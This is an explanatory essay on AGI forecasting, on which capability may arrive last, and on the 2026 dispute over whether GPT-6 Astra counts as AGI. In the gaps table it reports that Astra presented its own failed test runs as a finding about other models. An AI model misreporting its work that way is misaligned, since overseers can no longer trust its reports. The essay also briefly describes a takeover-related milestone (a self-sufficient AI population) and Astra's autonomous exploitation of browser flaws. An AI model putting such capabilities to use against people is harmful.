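The computing models estimate when developers will be able to afford a reference amount of computation, often one based on the human brain. Some of their inputs can be measured, but estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude. The models also assume that enough computation would produce AGI, and therefore that no milestone on the list needs a separate breakthrough.

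Metaculus forecasters have to predict an outcome that somebody can check, so the site sets specific tests, such as those described earlier for "weakly general" AI. As of July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for that milestone and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Sarma and colleagues think such specific definitions probably produce earlier dates than the broader definitions used in expert surveys. Forecasters on the site have a good record on short-term questions, but no one has a record of forecasting AGI.

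The available record of long-range predictions isn't encouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. The same research found that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever they made the prediction. The two latest AI Impacts surveys fall within that range, at 24 and 18 years. But the researchers surveyed did more than repeat a fixed interval, because the date they gave a 50% chance moved five years earlier in little more than a year.

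Extrapolating trends has at least produced a testable forecast. Sarma and colleagues wrote that if the recent acceleration in time horizons continued, AI agents might complete week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027. METR's November results suggest that this was about right for software work. But that milestone was itself a time horizon, only a few doublings beyond the data. Forecasting abilities that the time horizon doesn't measure would require another argument.

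Sarma and colleagues regard the shift toward earlier dates across several methods as a fairly strong signal. It would be stronger if the methods were independent, but the people who use them read the same research and see the same new models. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead forecasters and AI companies to make the same mistakes. They trust trends in computing power and investment more than any particular date, and recommend more forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, where forecasters can find out within a few years whether they were right.

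Such tournaments would also need clearer targets than AGI itself. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI would arrive, defining it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that it already existed, and 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample was small, but the respondents disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived, and better forecasting methods can't resolve that disagreement.

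## Predicting which capability will remain last

If one obstacle to AGI takes much longer to overcome than the others, forecasting AGI mostly means forecasting when that obstacle will be overcome. Since at least 1960, people have been guessing which obstacle will be last, and we can now check some of the early guesses.

### Earlier candidates

In 1960 the linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that computers would never translate ordinary text well without human help. His example was a children's story containing the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect a machine to hold all the everyday knowledge that such sentences require.

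Douglas Hofstadter made a similar guess about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that a program that could beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might sometimes turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion 18 years later.

Later researchers expected common sense to remain difficult for machines. HellaSwag, a benchmark from 2019, requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description of everyday events. At the time, people scored above 95% and the best models below 48%. GPT-4 scored about 95% in 2023, though it scores only 27 out of 100 under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

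Bar-Hillel and Hofstadter both started from how people translate or play chess. Bar-Hillel saw that good translation takes a great deal of everyday knowledge but wrongly believed machines couldn't get it, whereas Hofstadter was wrong about what chess requires.

### AI-complete problems

In the 1980s, computer scientists began to call some problems "AI-complete", meaning that anyone who solved one would have solved all of AI. Understanding language and interpreting images were common examples. If any milestone on a list is AI-complete, none of the others can remain once it is reached.

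The name comes from the theory of NP-complete problems. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as fitting a school's lessons into a timetable. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Mathematicians have proved that thousands of problems are NP-complete by showing how to do the translation.

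Nobody has a comparable proof for AI. No known procedure turns a good translation program into a robot that can do the laundry, and language models now translate well without being able to store new long-term memories. The idea may still hold for perfect translation of every possible text, which could require everything a human reader might know, but human translators don't meet that standard either.

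Passing an unrestricted conversation with expert judges is a better candidate for the last milestone. The physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold* that a sufficiently adversarial Turing test can probe almost any human ability. Judges could test long-term memory by continuing the conversation over several weeks, but they couldn't test physical tasks such as doing laundry.

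Some people now give continual learning a similar role. A system that could learn any job by doing it might acquire most of its other missing abilities on its own. Continual learning would then be one of the last problems people have to solve themselves, even if the system still lacked several other abilities when they solved it.

### Khoja's analysis of the remaining gaps

Khoja and Hiscott expected business-as-usual research, meaning steady improvement by known methods, to close every gap in GPT-5's scores except the one in long-term memory storage. They thought closing that gap would take what they call a standard breakthrough, like the first reasoning models, but probably not a paradigm shift like the Transformer.

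The evidence was stronger for some of these judgments than for others. Scores for visual reasoning and visual working memory were rising quickly. Some companies were already ahead of OpenAI in hearing and factual accuracy. The startup Sesame AI had better voice models than the largest companies, and Anthropic's Claude models made far fewer false statements than GPT-5.

They argued that the remaining reasoning errors came mainly from poor perception. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text instead of images. Enlarging an ARC-AGI puzzle without changing its logic also made models much worse at it, though people would hardly notice the difference.

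World modeling, an intuitive grasp of how physical things behave, had no such support. On IntPhys 2, a test from Meta in which models judge whether the events in a video are physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to raise these scores too, but this is the weakest of their business-as-usual judgments.

Long-term storage was different because companies freeze a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, when training ends. No score was rising that could be extrapolated, and no competitor was ahead. They still expected a single breakthrough to be enough, partly because researchers already had plausible ideas. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested updating a model's weights during a conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the weights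 as the model gains experience.

Khoja gave a 50% chance of a score above 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These estimates imply an average chance of about 20% a year until the end of 2028 and, if that score hasn't been reached by then, about 37% a year for the next two years. He therefore expected the obstacle to become easier to overcome with time, as it would if research were accumulating.

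The table compares the gaps with related results from 2026.

| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Related evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of the SPACE spatial test, and people averaged 88.9% | AI systems struggle to keep different views of a house consistent in freelance 3D work |
| World modeling | Slightly above chance on IntPhys 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 beat most specialized systems on a simulated robot test |
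| On-the-spot reasoning | Worse than most people on visual puzzles | 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, where early scores were under 5% |
| Hearing and speech | The largest companies trailed a startup | Audio is among the freelance work that AI does best |
| Speed | GPT-5 was slower than people at some visual, audio and computer tasks | Some digital art takes AI minutes and people hours |
| Visual working memory | GPT-5 scored 59.7% on the MindCube navigation test, below the human average | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's games, depending on the harness |
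| False statements | GPT-5 invented answers to over 30% of SimpleQA's factual questions | Astra presented its own failed test runs as a finding about other models |
| Long-term memory storage | Zero | Leading models improve somewhat with practice at a board game if they can take notes |

The newer results come from different tests, so they can't be combined into a new score out of 100. Reasoning has improved most clearly, and without a further breakthrough, as Khoja and Hiscott expected. The results suggest that the gaps in vision and factual accuracy remain. Long-term memory improved before the breakthrough Khoja and Hiscott had thought necessary, but only with the help of notes.

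### Continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known case for this candidate in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had spent, by his estimate, over a hundred hours building small tools from language models, and he found it hard to get humanlike work out of them because they don't improve with feedback as an employee does. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as easily as a person does.

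Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also named continual learning among the missing abilities when he told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

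In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel cited the companies' heavy spending on training skills into their models one at a time as evidence for his view. He argued that this spending would be pointless if a system that learns like a person were close. But companies may also spend this way because the skills bring in revenue now, or because they don't want to rely entirely on one line of research.

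*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) directly measures learning from experience by giving AI systems sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

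They measured learning as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 when it meets each problem fresh, and 55 when it can use its earlier experience, has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain, 25.4%, using the simplest method, which keeps the whole history in the model's context. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer and generally stronger model, gained 19.5% with the same method, so general ability doesn't seem to guarantee better learning.

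Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory software. This simple method beat ACE, which gained 8.6% and cost twice as much per run. Another memory program, Mem0, matched the simple method's gain when both used GPT-5.4, but its overall score was lower. None of the systems updated a model's weights, so the results provide little evidence about the solution Khoja and Hiscott had in mind.

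Epoch AI tested learning by letting models play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure and complicated board game, many times and take notes. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that scores stayed flat across 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives out of 21. A strategy guide added only two to three and a half objectives. The models had trouble both discovering good strategies and using the ones they were given, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

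Three months later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to Epoch AI. The best human player had used the card too, but Epoch AI then banned it because it wanted to measure broader learning than finding a single trick. Even with the ban, leading models now score higher on average than the typical human in Epoch AI's study, which had 13 participants.

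A high score alone doesn't show that a model has learned, because a strong model may play well from the start. Epoch AI therefore compares runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the extra practice added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setting and two to three to the scores of other leading models. In July the difference had been zero or negative.

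All of this learning is in the notes and summaries that models write for themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. The board game is too short to test that prediction.

Researchers have also made progress on changing the weights. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes work at MIT in which a model wrote its own training notes and used them to update its weights. A small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. The MIT researchers also found that repeated updates made their model worse at what it had learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and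 How to Start It Again*, but he has founded a company to build systems that never stop learning.

Continual learning would not be the last capability to arrive if a system kept improving over months in a real job but still lacked something else on the list. Douglas's prediction is harder to judge because he didn't say what would count as satisfying.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models don't understand the physical world and that training them on more text won't change this. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. Learning from video is harder than learning from text because a model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but not to every possible next frame. LeCun therefore wants systems to predict abstract descriptions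 of what will happen, such as "the cup falls", and ignore details like the pattern of the splash.

The best evidence for this candidate is that robots still work mostly in limited settings. But Fable 5.2's results on the simulated robot test suggest that a model trained largely on language can learn more about physical tasks than LeCun's argument implies. ARC Prize observed something related in Astra, which turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. However, the games have simple, fixed rules, so this falls far short of predicting how a wet towel will move.

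A general-purpose language model that could reliably do housework in unfamiliar homes would refute LeCun's view. If the model still couldn't learn a new job, physical understanding would not be the last obstacle. Some definitions of AGI, such as the one Khoja used, leave out physical skills. Under those definitions, robotics can't be the last capability to remain, but video understanding could be.

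### Reliability on long tasks

In 2023 Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, what the most likely reason would be if language models turned out to have little economic value. Sutskever thought this outcome unlikely, but his answer was reliability, because people would still have to check everything. Small errors add up over long tasks. Aguirre calculates that a task with 20 steps needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time, and 99.95% to succeed 99% of the time.

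Time horizons measure this gap. If a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32. For the best models of spring 2026, the ratio was only an eighth.

Errors in METR's estimates of task length could explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that models find some tasks much harder than others of the same length, probably because those tasks need an ability the models lack. Models would then be unreliable partly because they lack other abilities, and reliability would come last because it requires all of them.

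A system that succeeded on 99% of week-long projects but learned nothing lasting from them would refute the claim that reliability comes last. Current systems are far from that reliable. If they now succeed half the time on 40-hour tasks, and the curve relating success rate to task length has kept its shape, they succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about two and a half minutes. This estimate is very rough because few tests can measure such high success rates accurately.

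### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much it practices. By this standard, many famous successes were unimpressive. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the video game *StarCraft II* from 971,000 human games, about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game, and then practiced against itself for far longer.

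Sutskever's view has shifted toward this candidate. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considered a more fundamental problem than any missing skill.

With OpenAI's harness, Astra nearly always needed fewer actions than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3. This is strong evidence that efficient learning won't be the last capability to arrive, at least for short games with clear rules.

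Counting actions leaves out other resources a system uses. Astra's two headline results cost $26,000 and $19,000 to produce, and its earlier training may have included a great many games. Someone who thinks efficiency will come last could therefore ask for a test that limits computing power as well as actions, or one with tasks less like a game. They should set the limit before anyone runs the test.

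### Research judgment

Many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected AI to have more trouble coming up with good research ideas than carrying them out. Recent results support this. The research institute Ai2 (2026) reports that AI agents did reasonably well at finding papers and running code, but much less well at taking a research idea all the way to a finished result. METR's failure to get useful evaluation designs from leading models also supports this expectation.

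Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, disagrees. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports his view that AI is now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field, but still lacks specialist know-how, infrastructure and experimentation. Wang was responding to a claim on 21 November that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Mathematicians are still checking the proof.

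Even a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't test whether AI can choose good questions, since Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859 and mathematicians have agreed on its importance for generations. Wang's list also includes experimentation, and deciding which experiments are worth running is a large part of research judgment. He may disagree with the other researchers mainly about whether to call such judgment intelligence.

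A fair test of research judgment would have specialists choose between research proposals without knowing which came from AI, then follow the chosen ones to see what they produced. If AI's proposals did as well as those of good researchers while AI still lacked some other ability, research judgment would not be the last to arrive. The test could take years, so research judgment might be the last ability people recognize in AI even if AI acquires it before some others.

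### Two broader lists

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) lists 15 capabilities in which AI systems from mid-2024 fell short of human experts. For each, he estimated the chance that developers would reach human level by scaling up current methods, by adding known techniques, or only by inventing new ones. Some of his estimates follow.

| Capability | Scaling up | Known techniques | New techniques |
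|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Embodied intelligence | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Learning and memory | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Abstraction | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Self-awareness | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| World models | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Sentience | 5% | 10% | 85% |

Aguirre doesn't think AI needs sentience, the capacity for conscious experience, to be powerful. Of the other capabilities, he thinks world models are the most likely to need new techniques, twice as likely as learning and memory. Khoja and Hiscott rank learning and memory above world models. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, though, because a standard breakthrough might also include combining known techniques in a new way.

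Aguirre concludes from these estimates that existing or known techniques will probably be enough for broadly superhuman AI. This conclusion depends heavily on how the capabilities are related. If the 14 capabilities other than sentience were independent, the chance that none would need a new technique would be only about 14%. If they were all subject to the same uncertainty, the chance could be as high as 70%. Aguirre says they aren't independent, so the chance is probably between these figures.

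The skeptical list on the Effective Altruism Forum doesn't single out any of its six problems as the most likely to be solved last, and its author considered AGI very unlikely within five to ten years. The claim that language models have made no progress is now harder to defend for data efficiency, because Astra needed so few actions to learn new games. The author rejects simple benchmarks and prefers to judge research progress qualitatively. This avoids misleading proxies, but without a passing standard for each problem, a critic can't show that any of them has been solved.

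Continual learning and some form of physical or visual understanding appear on all three lists. This agreement is some evidence that both are difficult, but people who write such lists read one another's work, so the lists are not fully independent.

### Why the slowest obstacle may not be last

Even someone who knows which obstacle is hardest can be wrong about which will be overcome last. Suppose three obstacles remain, with independent exponential waiting times that average two, three and six years. Each obstacle's chance of being overcome first is proportional to one divided by its average wait, so the chances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

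For the six-year obstacle to be last, the other two must fall before it. If the two-year obstacle falls first, the three-year one then has a 2/3 chance of beating the six-year one. If the three-year obstacle falls first, the two-year one has a 3/4 chance. The chance that the slowest comes last is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 7/12 ≈ 58%.

The obstacle with an average wait of three years comes last 27% of the time, and the one with an average wait of two years comes last 15% of the time. Real forecasters do worse than this because they don't know the average waits.

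A prediction about the last obstacle also tends to become less accurate once it is widely believed, because companies move people and money to whatever seems to be holding them back. If extra effort cut the slowest obstacle's average wait from six years to three, its chance of coming last would fall from 58% to 39%. This may already be happening with continual learning, which several companies now treat as a priority.

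Some obstacles become apparent only after others have been overcome. In 2020, few people complained that language models couldn't learn on the job, because the models couldn't yet do the job. Now that models can take notes, evaluators have found that they often leave mistakes in those notes uncorrected. An outside audit of Epoch AI's board game test found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Asawa and colleagues saw models keep mistaken early beliefs even after feedback showed that those beliefs were wrong. Even a system with perfect storage would have to decide what to keep.

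*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for updating weights may be closer than most people assume, and that AGI could then come sooner than expected if no other major obstacle emerges. The field's history suggests that one might. Machines came to do well at chess, translation and common-sense tests, and each time researchers found other abilities that the machines lacked.

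A missing ability can also stop being an obstacle because another ability substitutes for it. Deep Blue used search where human players use judgment. A language model can look facts up instead of remembering them, and a long context can replace lasting memory for a few hours. If notes and long contexts worked well enough for a year-long job, companies might stop trying to update weights. Khoja and Hiscott's breakthrough would then never happen, and employers might not need it.

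### What a persistent zero shows

Despite these difficulties, some guesses are better than others. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities: reasoning, vision, hearing and long-term memory storage. By GPT-5, all except storage had improved. GPT-4's scores alone were little help in predicting which of the four would be slow to improve, but once the other three had risen, there was good reason to suspect storage.

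Suppose a forecaster thinks an ability is equally likely to be easy, with an average wait of two years, or hard, with an average wait of ten. If it hasn't arrived after two and a half years, roughly the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the chance that it is hard rises from 50% to 73%. The delay is weaker evidence of difficulty if nobody was working on the ability, since neglect could also explain it.

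A score of zero is less useful for predicting dates. Forecasters can still learn from laboratory results and from how long similar problems took to solve, so the blog post *Continual Learning* goes too far when it argues that, without measurable progress on long-term memory storage, nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. But forecasters should allow for a sudden jump, like o3's on ARC-AGI-1.

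## Deciding whether a system that passes the list is AGI

Once developers have overcome the last obstacle on a list, someone still has to decide whether the result is AGI. In September 2026, two well-known executives said that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI, but people with different standards disagreed.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era. He expected people to look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Speaking for himself, he added, "I do think we're there", according to AGI Society. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept,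 according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials.

The remark about Microsoft matters because its agreement with OpenAI once had a clause that the arrival of AGI would trigger. The companies have since replaced it with fixed terms, 虎嗅网 reports. While the clause was in force, OpenAI could not have declared AGI without legal consequences. By September, Brockman could say it without those consequences, so his statement is weaker evidence of what the company would defend in court.

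Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", and added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with another 400,000 on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He had also said earlier in the year that AGI existed. He defined it then as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). He didn't give a new definition in September, and if he still held the earlier one, AGI had arrived before Astra.

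Astra's most quoted scores (62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness) come from ARC Prize's games. ARC Prize called the model meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met that standard in the games, by ARC Prize's count of actions, but the games are a small sample of human skills. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own successors. Such tests would need human results for comparison, because few people could pass a hard test of either, and an AI that failed one would not necessarily be less general than a person.

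Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions, and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had made a longer argument before Astra's release, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They point out that researchers introduced the term AGI for systems that cope flexibly with unfamiliar situations, and object that people who say AGI is already here have replaced that standard with high scores on familiar tests. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly answer that objection, because the model had to work out games it had never seen, but they don't show that the model can cope with unfamiliar problems in a workplace, which are more open-ended.

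### Which tests Astra has taken

AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since Turing. It found direct evidence from Astra in reasoning, mathematics, computer use, browsing, programming, cybersecurity, science and office work. The scores vary widely. Astra is close to perfect on the hardest FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a multi-step workflow.

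The evidence for other tests comes from earlier GPT models. One is Turing's imitation game, which GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. Another is the Lovelace Test, which Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed in 2001 as a test of originality. A system passes if it creates something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. This suits older, hand-written programs better than neural networks, because a network's designers usually can't explain in detail how it produced any particular sentence. A dull poem might therefore pass as easily as a brilliant one.

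Several well-known proposals require a body or a long time. In the coffee test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a machine has to enter an ordinary house and work out how to make coffee. In the robot student test, it has to enroll at a university, attend classes and earn a degree. None of the fields in which AGI Society reports results for Astra involves a robot, and nobody knows how a robot running Astra would do. A degree also takes years, and Astra had been public for a week when the comparison appeared.

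AGI Society concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet establish that Astra is AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026). It distinguishes untested abilities from failures, and Astra's results from those of other models. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model, so it is poor evidence that Astra can do original mathematics.

An untested ability counts neither for nor against Astra, but some of its test results count against the claim that it is AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Astra failed more than half of AutomationBench and about four-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. 虎嗅网 also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran on its own. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four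 months. One badly run shop proves little, and people run shops badly too, but these results fall well short of the charter's definition.

### The Marcus–Brundage list

Marcus offered a specific alternative in December 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, who had until recently advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, bet on ten tasks. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight by the end of 2027. AGI Society reports that the two regard doing eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

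| Task | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Unsettled, since a fair test needs films made after the model's training |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Unsettled, for the same reason |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious falsehoods | Unsettled, because models still misreport facts |
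| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly done, in ARC-AGI-3's simple games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unsettled, with praise from users but no agreed error rate |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert user | Partly done, since models write programs this long but not reliably without bugs |
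| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human involvement | Open |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | Open |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement | Open, with several mathematical proofs under review |
| Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Partly done, for many recent proofs |

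Marcus estimated in September that Astra might meet one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). The last task looks closest to being met. Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with computer-checked proofs, but the task requires this for any proof. No news since then has clearly brought another task closer. For example, the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't clearly qualify, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude and the list requires little or no human involvement.

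The law shows how hard the unsettled tasks are to grade. In OpenAI's launch announcement, the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal AI company, says that Astra separates documents from established records and notices unsupported assumptions. This is encouraging, but it comes from a business partner. To settle the task, someone would have to collect many briefs and look up every case they cite.

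The list also requires more than human-level ability. A well-educated adult could probably manage the film, the novel, the obituary and the video game. A good legal brief takes a lawyer, long programs take a programmer, and formal proofs take a mathematician. Someone who could do all seven would still need to write a Pulitzer-caliber book or an Oscar-caliber screenplay, or make a Nobel-caliber discovery, to reach eight. Passing would therefore be excellent evidence of general intelligence, but failing is hardly any evidence against it, because nearly every human would fail too.

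Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes much the same complaint. The consultancy objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had also helped to write the ten-ability definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published. The accusation is only half fair, because Marcus did choose the harder of two standards, but the bet is ten months older than the definition, so he didn't invent it in response to Astra. His choice probably didn't affect his verdict, since the definition requires full marks for long-term memory storage, and leading models still depend on notes for that.

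Forrester's analysts classify Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools, though they concede that it learns only within a session and collaborates unreliably. Marcus and Forrester therefore agree on most of what Astra can do, and they would still disagree about the label even if they agreed on all of its abilities.

### Whether there is a finish line

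In 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model had set off an earlier round of the same dispute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI isn't a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see whether it had worked and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

To explain why nobody could observe the moment, they imagine a future system with o3's design but far more skill at finding and using things online. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess program. It would meet some definitions of AGI but would probably still fail at many real jobs, partly because it couldn't learn a new skill from experience. They think AGI has many definitions because people care about its effects on the world but have to define it by properties of the system.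 The same system can have large or small effects depending on where people use it, so it would only make sense to judge in retrospect that it was AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect no immediate effects from AGI because new technology spreads slowly. Businesses took decades to reorganize around electricity and computers, and they will have to build products, train staff and change their procedures to use AI. Workers will also move to whatever tasks machines can't yet do, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" will keep changing. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting lead, since the knowledge needed to build AI models spreads quickly.

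September 2026 went roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Two executives declared AGI, and nothing visibly changed as a result. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that the market didn't react. Economists told her that if investors expected AI to cause explosive growth, real interest rates should rise, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. But investors may not have believed Huang. The lack of reaction would support Narayanan and Kapoor only if Astra really were AGI, which is in dispute.

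虎嗅网 draws the opposite conclusion from the same disagreement, arguing that if a system had really crossed the threshold, the debate would be over. This assumes that AGI would be obvious, and the history of the Turing test suggests otherwise. GPT-4.5's pass settled very little because people no longer agreed on what a pass would mean. More test results also wouldn't resolve the disagreement between Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and finds that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, as Musser reports.

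Their point about effects is weaker. A label has immediate effects when someone writes it into a law or, as OpenAI and Microsoft once did, a contract. The argument from slow adoption relies on past technologies, none of which could help businesses adopt them. It's weakest for the AI industry, which automates its own research as fast as it can, so a system could speed up AI development long before most offices had learned to use it.

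### Thresholds that matter without the label

Someone who accepts that "AGI" names no particular point can still watch for specific abilities that would change what governments and companies need to do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang name several in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). An AI with the skills of an expert hacker or virologist would help terrorists attack power grids or design a pathogen. An AI that could locate hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers would undermine deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack.

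A system could cross one of these thresholds without being general. An AI virologist doesn't need to remember last week's conversations or be good at comedy, so it could arrive well before a system that passes every item on a list for AGI. Whether a system's AGI score is 57 or 90 therefore matters little to someone worried about these dangers.

OpenAI says that Astra, for example, is the first model to cross the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks largely by itself. In testing, it discovered and used two such flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. Business Standard reports that OpenAI responded by restricting the most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. Crossing this threshold had an immediate effect, even though people were still arguing about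 whether Astra was AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that the effect came from a company's decision about access, which fits their view that capability and power differ. But OpenAI could make that decision in time only because it had defined the threshold and tested for it before release.

Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes a much more distant milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This means a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power plants, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to repair buildings and power lines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and find substitutes when materials ran out. She thinks such a population might exist within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

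Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI because nobody could think it had already happened, and because it is closely tied to a danger she studies. AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon shut down too. The milestone also depends on deployment, so if an AI could run a power station but people still ran them all, the AI population wouldn't be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects the companies that make chips and AI to automate within a couple of years of being able to.

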